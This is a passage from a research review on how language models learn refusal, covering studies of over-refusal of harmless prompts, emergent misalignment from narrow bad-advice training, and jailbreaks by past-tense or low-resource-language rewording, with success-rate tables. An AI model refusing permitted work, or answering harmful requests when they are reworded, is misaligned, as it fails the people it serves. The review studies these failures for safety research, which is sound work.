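The two results are compatible if refusal depends on a large group of examples that can substitute for one another. Deleting 1,600 of them leaves many others, but deleting up to 6,000 may leave too few. Rosser and Lee also had more success choosing documents with a language-model judge or a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations) than with influence functions. The removal result doesn't rule out memorization, because under all three accounts a model that has seen hardly any refusals should rarely refuse.

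### What a single refusal teaches

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, examined individual training pairs more closely. They first approximated the refusal behavior of Llama 3.2 3B with a linear formula that predicts how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't". To choose the formula's inputs, they used a tool that breaks the model's activations into recognizable features, such as "violent scene requests", and selected 75 that were more active on either harmful or harmless prompts.

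The formula gives each feature a weight, W, calculated as

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where X records the features' activity on each test prompt, Y records the log-probability of "I can't", and λI is a penalty that keeps the weights small. For each of 200 training pairs, Habibi and colleagues let the model take one training step on that pair alone and measured how X and Y changed. From these changes they calculated how the pair had shifted the weight of every feature. Half of the pairs were refusals of harmful requests, and the other half were helpful answers to harmless ones.

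Some of the effects were easy to understand. The model often failed to refuse requests to characterize religious or ethnic groups. The training pair that most strengthened the link between the feature for such requests and refusal was a refusal to "identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English". Refusals of harmful requests generally strengthened this link more than helpful answers did. They changed the feature's activity about as much as helpful answers did but raised the probability of "I can't" more.

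Other effects were much broader than the request would suggest. One pair contained a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, but it also strengthened the link to refusal for demeaning portrayals of protected groups and for harmless trivia questions. It weakened the link between the feature for copyright requests and refusal. A refusal to compare long and thick penises mainly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information.

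Separately stored exceptions should have narrower effects than these. But the spread to trivia questions doesn't look like the result of a clear concept of harm either, and the experiment's design may have encouraged it. Habibi and colleagues added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal, so each one trained the model to produce the same opening whatever the request was. The linear formula also classified only 64–70% of test prompts correctly, so some of the shifts may reflect the formula's errors more than the model's behavior.

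They then tested whether removing pairs with misplaced effects would improve the model. Training on all 200 pairs raised the share of harmful prompts it refused from 74% to 97%, but lowered its overall accuracy from 85.0% to 79.5% because it refused more harmless prompts. When human reviewers removed the pairs with misplaced effects, accuracy recovered to 84.0% and the model still refused 96% of harmful prompts. Some pairs may therefore cause more false refusals than others. The evidence is weak, though, because the accuracy figures come from 200 prompts and one training run per condition, and the test did not include removing pairs at random for comparison.

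### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong medical advice, can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful comparison for refusal, which a model also has to extend beyond its training examples.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. A language-model judge classified 45% of the answers as misaligned. They repeated each removal experiment with 12 training runs to reduce the effect of chance.

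Removing a random 20% of the bad advice barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it only to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Some examples clearly had more effect than others, but no fifth of them caused most of the misalignment.

Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, still gave roughly the same misalignment rate as training on all 5,900. With the total amount of training held constant, repeating the most influential 1% of examples produced most of the misalignment, while repeating the least influential 1% barely increased it. The most influential examples were therefore nearly enough to cause the misalignment on their own, but they weren't necessary when the model was trained on the others.

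Influence also varied gradually. When Paulo and colleagues divided the ranking into tenths and trained a model on each, the model trained on the top tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the bottom tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. Influential answers tended to be more blatantly wrong and more confident, though these qualities explained only part of the ranking. One influential answer advised a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an experienced engineer who had asked for an advanced one.

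The ranking also depended on the model. For bad career advice, rankings from repeated training of the same model correlated at 0.75–0.85, but rankings from some pairs of different models were unrelated or opposite. An example's influence therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned, not just on how harmful the example is.

Rosser and Lee ran a similar test in which they knew which data caused the misalignment. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations produced a misalignment rate of 18.7%. Deleting 6,000 documents at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, and deleting the 6,000 ranked highest by EK-FAC lowered it to 12.2%. A language-model judge identified nearly all of the bad advice, and removing the documents it chose eliminated the misalignment. Deleting by EK-FAC rank left 1,751 bad examples in place, which was evidently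 enough to sustain most of the effect.

This makes the deletion result for refusal harder to interpret. If deleting supposedly influential examples has little effect, influence may be spread across many examples, or the method may have missed some of the ones that matter.

### How concentrated is the influence?

Many training examples appear to contribute to a model's general tendency to refuse, though some contribute more than others. Deleting 1,600 highly ranked examples hardly changed this tendency, and Bianchi et al. and Pham et al. found that models can learn much of it from a few hundred safety examples. Many examples seem to teach roughly the same thing, so a model can do without most of them. This fits a general rule better than a collection of memorized exceptions.

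But the exception account is about individual refusals, and these studies mostly measured averages. Luo and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on 300 harmful prompts taken together. An example that completely determined the refusal of one prompt and had no effect on the other 299 could rank well below an example that slightly affected all 300. Deleting the top-ranked examples would therefore leave most memorized exceptions untouched. Grosse and colleagues did analyze responses one at a time and found that influence was spread across many examples, but the models they studied had no safety training.

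None of these studies measured Feldman's memorization score for refusals. The score compares how often models get a training example right when they have trained on it and when they haven't. Luo and colleagues came close when they retrained a model without 1,600 examples, but they tested it on prompts other than the deleted ones.

Feldman and Zhang's image method would be practical here, because safety fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch. With 2,000 refusals and 200 fine-tuning runs that each left out a random 30%, every refusal would be missing from about 60 runs and present in about 140. For each refusal, researchers could compare how often the two groups of models declined the request. They could also check whether refusals of new requests ever depend on a single training example, as some correct answers did in the image experiments.

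## Does refusal carry over to reworded requests and unseen kinds of harm?

If a model has memorized its refusals, it should refuse less reliably the less a request resembles those in its safety training. A request can be new in at least three ways. Suppose safety training included a request for a scam email. A paraphrase asks for the same email in other words. A change of form makes the request in another language, tense or style. A request for a computer virus involves a new kind of harm.

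The three accounts of refusal make different predictions about each:

| What is new | Exception account | Surface-rule account | Concept account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording (paraphrase) | Refusal weakens as the wording moves away from the stored request | The model refuses if the cue is still there | The model refuses |
| The form | The model mostly complies | The model refuses only if the cue survives the change, which it may not in translation | The model refuses |
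| The kind of harm | The model complies | The model refuses only if the request shares a cue with harms in the training data | The model refuses if it recognizes the harm |

These predictions are hard to test on commercial models because developers rarely publish their safety data. A tense or language that seems new to outsiders may have been in that data. The most informative experiments are therefore the ones where the researchers did the safety training themselves.

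### Paraphrases

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, paraphrased 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks by machine-translating them into another language and back. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused on average 82% of the original requests and 81% of the paraphrases. Developers may well have trained on these benchmarks, but if the models had memorized the original wording, they should have refused the originals noticeably more often than the paraphrases.

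Individual decisions were less stable than the averages. Zhou and colleagues also tried each request in Chinese, in a mixture of English and Chinese, as an indirect question, and as a hypothetical question. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one of these four versions. Chance doesn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers gave two of the models the original wording five times, the judge's safety label never changed.

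Responses to harmless prompts were about as unstable. For 6–18% of 250 harmless prompts, the models answered the original wording but refused at least one other version. The loss of memorized refusals can't explain these new refusals. Rewording probably changes mainly decisions that were already borderline.

### The past tense

In 2024, putting a harmful request in the past tense often got models to answer it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested ten models on 100 harmful requests from ten categories. The table shows the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4. A reworded request counted if any of 20 attempts drew an unsafe answer.

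| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3 mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing 20 attempts makes the gap look larger, but a single attempt still succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. The past-tense success rate on GPT-4o was also lower under a stricter judge, at 65% instead of 88%.

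Rewording requests in the past tense got most models to comply almost every time when the requests were about hacking, fraud or economic harm. It worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in those categories contain more words that signal harm whatever the tense, and the surface-rule account predicts that models would refuse such requests more often.

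However, the past tense also changes a request's meaning. It turns a request for help into a question about history, and many such questions deserve an answer. A model with a concept of harm could reasonably treat past-tense requests more leniently, though not to the point of giving usable instructions.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether more training would close the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, all paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied how many ordinary conversations they mixed in. They measured false refusals on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

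| Refusals as a share of the added training data | Unsafe answers, past tense | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests that it had never trained on, so it can't simply have memorized the 50 in its training data. In the mixes with few ordinary conversations, some of the improvement must have come from refusing more requests of all kinds. The 2% mix is better evidence of a targeted change, because unsafe answers fell by two thirds while false refusals rose by only 3 percentage points.

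The gap was still there in late 2025. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested 60 requests about crime and misconduct in Nigeria, each written in several tenses. In English, the share of safe answers fell from 62% in the present tense to 17% in the past tense for GPT-5.1, from 27% to 8% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 40% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures aren't comparable with those from 2024. The models gave unsafe answers to many of the direct requests too, perhaps because some were about things like cheating in exams, which developers may not want models to refuse. But rewording requests in the past tense lowered safety in all three models, and rewording them in the future tense raised it.

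Developers seem able to close particular gaps. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) reports that a retrospective framing had worked on GPT-4o-family models about half the time, but two GPT-5-family models refused all 50 requests that used it. Their refusals named the framing, which suggests that their training had covered it.

### Other languages

The past-tense study cited earlier research in which preference training in English also made models safer in other languages. It proposed that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but not in different tenses. Later evidence suggests that transfer between languages does occur but depends on how much text in each language a model was trained on.

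*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models on the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with a share above 1%, such as English and Japanese. The models refused 78.9% in the middle group, which included Arabic and Hindi, and 43.9% in languages with a share below 0.1%, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

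The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the rarer languages, so they weren't simply confused by them. The size of the drop also depended on the model. From the most to the least common language group, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 94.5% to 70.3% in Gemma 2 9B and from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5 7B.

The gap between languages has mostly closed in newer and larger models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail, a 2023 benchmark of harmful prompts in several languages, on 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The two rates were within 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The rate in the first three languages was higher by 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4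 for Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judges, found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. A small gap doesn't prove that refusal transferred from English, because the developers may have added safety training in more languages. The gap also may not be small for every language or kind of request. On Said and Sani's Nigerian requests, GPT-5.1 gave safe answers 45% of the time in English and 31% in Hausa, while Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa than in English.

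Changing a prompt's language can also make models refuse more often. Lee and colleagues examined 1,047 cases in which a model's decision differed between English and Korean versions of an adversarial prompt. In 711 of them, the model complied in English and refused in Korean. The jailbreaks were originally written in English and may have worked less well in translation, which could explain part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreaks, the difference shrank in closed models and reversed in open ones.

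A few of Lee and colleagues' examples do look like missing cases. Llama 4 Maverick refused a request about smuggling between Mexico and the United States but answered a matching one about China and Korea. The model may have stored a refusal for one border and not the other, or it may have learned more about one border than the other. Lee and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such gaps are.

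### Training on one kind of harm and testing on another

Unseen kinds of harm provide the clearest test of the exception account. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled the safety training themselves. They were looking for "emergent alignment", the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training in good behavior makes a model behave better in general.

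The researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B to be helpful but not to refuse. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. The 500 harmful requests covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" copies, but all concerned either harassment or illegal acts for the "narrow" copies.

Another language model wrote the safe answers by revising harmful ones to fit a written set of principles. Del Pinal and colleagues used four such sets. Three followed ethical traditions, namely consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (based on duties) and virtue ethics (based on character). The fourth required the model to serve human goals. They trained one broad and two narrow copies for each set, making 12 models in total.

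The researchers also removed overlapping cases. A harassment request that involves poison, for example, would give the model some practice at refusing chemical threats. Two AI judges screened 700 harassment requests for chemical or biological content and removed 2. They also screened 700 requests about illegal acts for misinformation and found none. The harassment-only models therefore had no training examples about chemical or biological harm, and the illegal-acts-only models had none about misinformation.

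The models then answered 240 requests from HarmBench, a separate benchmark, five times each. The table shows the percentage of answers that another AI judge rated harmful, averaged across the four sets of principles. Bold marks the kinds of harm that the researchers had screened out of training.

| Test requests | No safety training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
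| All | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | **39%** | 9% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | **20%** |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Illegal activities | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |

Training only on harassment cut harmful answers about chemical and biological threats from 98% to 39%, two thirds of the improvement from broad training. For misinformation, training only on illegal acts achieved about 86% of the improvement from broad training. If each kind of harm needed its own stored refusals, the bold figures should have stayed close to those in the "no safety training" column.

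Similarity to the training data still mattered. The harassment-only models did best on harassment and worst on chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, where broad training was much more effective. The illegal-acts-only models matched the broadly trained models on chemical and biological requests, but their training data may have included similar requests, because the researchers had screened it only for misinformation.

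Transfer also depended on the principles used in training. Among the harassment-only models, the one trained to serve human goals gave harmful answers to 52% of misinformation requests, compared with 9% for the one trained on virtue ethics. All the training answers explained why the model was refusing, and stock refusals might not have transferred as well.

The training even changed the models' stated ethical views. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models about statements such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". The harassment-only model with consequentialist principles gave utilitarian answers to 84% of the utilitarianism questions and duty-based answers to 32% of the deontology questions. The harassment-only model with deontological principles gave utilitarian answers to 35% of the former and duty-based answers to 96% of the latter. The result is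 less surprising because the training answers often used the language of these theories, but it is still hard to explain as a set of memorized refusals.

The experiment used one fairly small model and only two pairs of screened categories. The chemical and biological category wasn't limited to weapons, since one of its test requests was about where to buy party drugs. Even so, every narrow model was far safer than the original on the kind of harm screened out of its training.

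### Where the general concept comes from

Mistral 7B must have learned during pretraining what makes chemical weapons dangerous, since five hundred examples about harassment can't have taught it that. Del Pinal and colleagues similarly think that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from pretraining text, and that safety training brings out one of them. On this view, a model trained to refuse requests involving harassment takes on the character of someone with scruples, who would also refuse to help with a poisoning.

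Research on emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes findings that models trained on different kinds of narrow bad behavior develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment. The researchers who found this argue that the general representation is more stable than a narrow one and has more influence on how models predict pretraining text.

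We therefore can't conclude that safety training alone teaches models a concept of harm. But the exception account is about whether a refusal depends on its own training example, wherever the model learned what harm is. The harassment-only models refused chemical and biological requests even though their safety training included no such examples, so by Feldman's measure they hadn't memorized those refusals from that training.

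If 500 training examples about harassment can make a model refuse requests involving chemical threats, something general must connect the two, and the exception account, unlike the rule-based accounts, includes no such connection. A defender of the exception account could reply that the memorized cases come from pretraining. Web text contains many scenes in which people refuse to do terrible things, and a model might store them separately until safety training activates them all. But the model would still need a general connection between these cases for examples about harassment to activate the rest.

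Pretraining may also explain why Bianchi et al. and Pham et al. needed only a few hundred safety examples. If a pretrained model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training only has to teach it to refuse the harmful ones.

### Why topics transfer better than forms

A change of form, like compression, seems able to weaken the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. Aziz and colleagues found evidence of this in the languages where refusal failed. Using only the more common languages, they computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then gave any new prompt x a harmfulness score:

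s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the model's activation on the prompt, v is the direction from harmless to harmful, and the score measures how far the activation lies along that direction. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in some languages where the model refused few harmful prompts.

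In the rarer languages, however, harmful requests scored lower on average. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 5, and that harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless ones average 1 in English and −1 in Yoruba. The score still separates harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba, but most of the harmful ones score below 5, so the model answers them.

Raising the score should then restore refusal, and it often did. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction v to the models' activations, refusal in the rarer languages rose, although they had to add more of it than in common languages. They also built a classifier, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rarer language, to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. This widened the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage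 points without changing the models' weights.

Weak recognition probably still causes some failures. The models still failed to refuse some prompts after the change, and the classifier transferred less well in Llama than in the other two models. Researchers have run this kind of test on only a few rare languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out a similar limitation in a 2025 study of 14 languages. That study reported near-perfect transfer of the refusal direction, but it described only three of its languages as mid- or low-resource.

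The same explanation may apply to requests reworded in the past tense, though the evidence is thinner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read summaries of the reasoning that OpenAI's o1 models produce before answering. According to the summaries of successful attacks, the model often recognized that the request might be harmful but answered anyway because the question was about history.

A plain English request for a new kind of harm, such as a chemical weapon, is still openly harmful, so it can score high even if the model's safety training covered only harassment. This would also explain why Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that attack success varied more between jailbreak styles than between topics. But Del Pinal and colleagues didn't measure harmfulness scores in their models, so the explanation for new kinds of harm is still a conjecture.

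The exception account fits this pattern worst, because it doesn't explain well why refusal transferred from harassment to chemical threats, or why training on 50 past-tense requests protected against 50 others. The pure concept account doesn't fit either, since translating a harmful request can weaken refusal without making the request less harmful. The best fit is a general rule based on how harmful a request appears to the model, which depends partly on the request's language, tense and style.

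A broad rule based on surface features could produce much of the same pattern. Most HarmBench requests sound like someone asking for help with wrongdoing, and the harassment-only models may have learned to refuse anything that sounds that way. Del Pinal and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests and questions about ethics, but not on harmless requests with the same tone, which a model following such a rule would also refuse.

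## Why do models refuse harmless requests that look harmful?

Models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which suggests that they follow a general rule based on wording or topic rather than harm. If they memorized each refusal as an exception, learning to refuse one harmful request shouldn't affect harmless requests that resemble it. Memorized exceptions in language usually don't spread to similar words. For example, knowing that the past tense of "go" is "went" doesn't lead people to say "hent" instead of "hoed".

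In 2023, Meta varied the amount of safety data in Llama 2's training and measured how often the model refused harmless requests. It collected 210 "borderline" prompts that contain alarming words but ask for nothing harmful. One asks for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a kind of candy, and the model answered that crack is a dangerous and illegal drug. As the safety data increased, the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% on these prompts, but only from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary ones, or from one refusal to eight.

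Adding more safety data also changed how the model interpreted words. One test question was about the taste of "sex in a pan", which is a dessert. Without safety data, the model described a dish, though not the right one. With a tenth of the safety data, it described a sexual activity, and with half, it refused to answer.

### How common are false refusals?

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech, and others ask about violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

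The table shows the original results. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
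| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. Most of their examples fit that explanation, but some don't. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in games, films and other safe contexts, and usually showed that it had noticed the context. For example, it declined to explain how to kill someone in Call of Duty, "whether in a video game or in real life". Without the system prompt, it explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but wouldn't help someone beat their partner at checkers, a difference that no simple rule about alarming words would produce.

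Llama 2 fully refused far fewer safe prompts without the system prompt, even though its weights, and therefore any memorized cases, were the same in both tests. A general tendency to refuse, which instructions can strengthen or weaken, explains this more easily than a set of memorized exceptions.

Recent models rarely fail XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026 on XSTest and on newer, harder collections of harmless prompts. These are the shares they refused:

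| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

A separate filter stopped Claude Opus 5 from answering another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 13.0% of the FalseReject prompts, so its users would see more refusals than the table shows. OR-Bench-Hard is deliberately made up of prompts that strong models still struggle with.

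A model could score near-perfectly on XSTest without having learned to judge harm, because the prompts have been public since 2023 and developers can train on them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, for example, used all 250 safe prompts to train its remedy for false refusals. A model that learned these prompts one by one would have memorized exceptions to an overbroad rule of refusing, whereas the exception account proposes that the refusals are the memorized exceptions.

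How often a model refuses harmful requests doesn't fully explain how often it refuses harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash refused 94.9% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8%, but Haiku refused three times as many of the harmless FalseReject prompts.

### Could a memory of similar cases explain them?

Memorized cases can affect similar ones, as when "lit" replaced "lighted". A model might store the harmful requests from its training, compare each new request with them, and refuse if the closest match is close enough. With this kind of nearest-neighbor memory, a model could refuse a request for the Christmas Crack recipe without using any general rule, because the request resembles a stored one about crack cocaine.

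Neural networks may tend to rely on similarity to stored examples rather than on general rules. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted experiments from cognitive psychology to tell the two apart and found that standard neural networks relied on examples. Their experiments tested category learning, not refusal.

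*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the idea a mathematical form. Training a model to refuse a request x changes its probability of refusing another request x′ roughly in proportion to their similarity:

ΔP(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K compares the gradients for two requests, so it is large when weight changes that affect one also affect the other. K stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout safety training, and refusals of both rose together. After training on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples, two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, refused over 90% of harmful prompts but also more than 20% of the look-alikes. The same safety training caused fewer false refusals when the researchers first trained the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently.

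This explains how refusal spreads, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned a rule, because any network that learns in small steps follows roughly the same equation. If K is high because two requests share the word "kill", then spreading by similarity is the same as learning a rule about "kill". The two explanations predict different results when a request keeps the cue but changes in other ways. A model that learned a surface rule should still refuse, while one that memorized similar requests should refuse less often the further the new request is from them.

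### Taking the harm out of harmful requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how false refusal changes with distance from the training data. They had GPT-4o list the harmless elements of each harmful training request, then write a new request that kept those elements and dropped the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new request, they repeated the extraction. For example, one training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents, and the harmless version asked how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They call the harmless content that remains a refusal trigger, because a model may learn to associate it with refusing.

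GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept every entity and action but changed the words. Level 2 could drop one element, and Level 3 could drop any number. At Level 3, the filing-cabinet request became a request to discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B whose safeguards other developers had removed. Training minimized a weighted sum:

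α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to ordinary requests)

With α = 1, the model learned only from refusals. The table shows how many of the harmless requests it refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Level 1 (new wording) | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| Level 2 (one element may go) | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
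| Level 3 (any elements may go) | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so the refusals can't have depended on the exact wording. This is evidence against word-for-word memorization and the crudest surface rules. Removing content had a larger effect. With α = 0.2, refusals fell by about a third between Level 1 and Level 3, as we would expect if the model refused requests that resembled memorized examples. But it still refused 45.4% of the Level 3 requests, many of which were as bland as the one about office documents. Memorized examples could explain those refusals only if they affected requests very different from themselves.

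A surface rule could produce the same gradual decline. Suppose the model refuses a request only if it contains a particular cue, such as retrieving documents, and Level 3 rewording removes the cue from 36% of those requests. The refusal rate would then fall from 71% to about 46%, even though each decision was all or nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to keep the cue and change everything else, or remove only the cue.

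Xue and colleagues also found that ordinary questions a model refused produced internal activations closer to those for the triggers than ordinary questions it answered did. This finding is ambiguous in the same way, because a shared cue would also bring the activations closer together.

To reduce false refusals, they tried different sets of harmless examples in the Llama model's training data. The model refused 95.75% of grade-school math problems with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, but only 0.99% with 248 examples built from the triggers.

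If the model decided what to refuse by comparing requests with memorized examples, it should have answered the math problems, since a math problem should resemble something among 22,000 ordinary instructions more than it resembles a burglary request. More likely, the model had learned to separate Alpaca from the harmful requests by some broad difference in style or subject, and it grouped math problems with the harmful requests. That shortcut stopped working with the trigger-based examples because they differed from the harmful requests in little except harm.

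The model's refusal rate depended on how closely the harmless examples matched the harmful ones. It refused 60% of the questions in a collection of everyday dialogue when the researchers built the harmless examples from Level 3 rewordings, compared with 21% when they used the original triggers.

The better-matched examples didn't give the model a reliable concept of harm. It still refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and its compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The near-total refusal of math problems seems to depend on the details of training. Qwen2.5 7B refused only 30% of them after training with Alpaca, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used a similar mixture but didn't report such extreme refusal.

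### What stock refusals teach

The answers in safety data also affect how far refusal spreads to harmless requests. A typical answer contains a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* trained four models on the same harmful requests but varied whether the answers contained only the statement, only the rationale, or both. Each training set also included 1,024 ordinary examples.

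The table shows false refusal rates on XSTest as the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048. The rates are high partly because the judge counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as refusals.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 84% | 61% → 65% | 29% → 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% → 59% | 51% → 57% | 25% → 32% |
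| Gemma 2 9B | 50% → 60% | 56% → 58% | 32% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% → 80% | 63% → 66% | 35% → 46% |

Training on rationales alone led to the fewest false refusals in every model and at every dataset size, but it made the models slightly less safe. With 256 examples, models trained on rationales complied with 3–6% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 0–2% for models trained on statements.

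The harmful requests were the same in all three versions, so a model that compared new requests with memorized ones would have had the same set to compare against each time. The difference must come from the answers. A model can learn when to say "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" from a crude cue, because that answer suits any harmful request. To explain why counterfeiting is illegal, it has to use more of the request's meaning, because the explanation suits only requests about counterfeiting. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 8B falsely refused 20% of XSTest prompts when trained on rationales that named the requested action, and 34% when trained on rationales that referred only to "such a request".

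A fixed opening can increase false refusals even if the opening itself doesn't refuse anything. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every training rationale raised the Llama model's false refusal rate from 29% to 56%. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model trained with this opening recommended a professional, while the model trained on rationales without it explained how to use epoxy putty.

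Varying the refusal wording reduced false refusals in the Llama model but made no difference in Gemma. With 15 different refusal statements before the rationales, Llama falsely refused 45% of XSTest prompts, down from 61% with the usual statements but still well above the 29% with rationales alone.

The type of answer a model was trained on affected false refusals more than the model's size did. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B usually had fewer false refusals than the smaller versions in the table when trained on the same type of answer, although Llama 3.1 70B had more when trained on statements alone (62% vs. 52%). But when the answers included a refusal statement, the two large models falsely refused 47–62% of XSTest prompts, more than the smaller versions did when trained on rationales alone. Limited capacity to memorize exact cases therefore probably isn't the main cause of false refusals.

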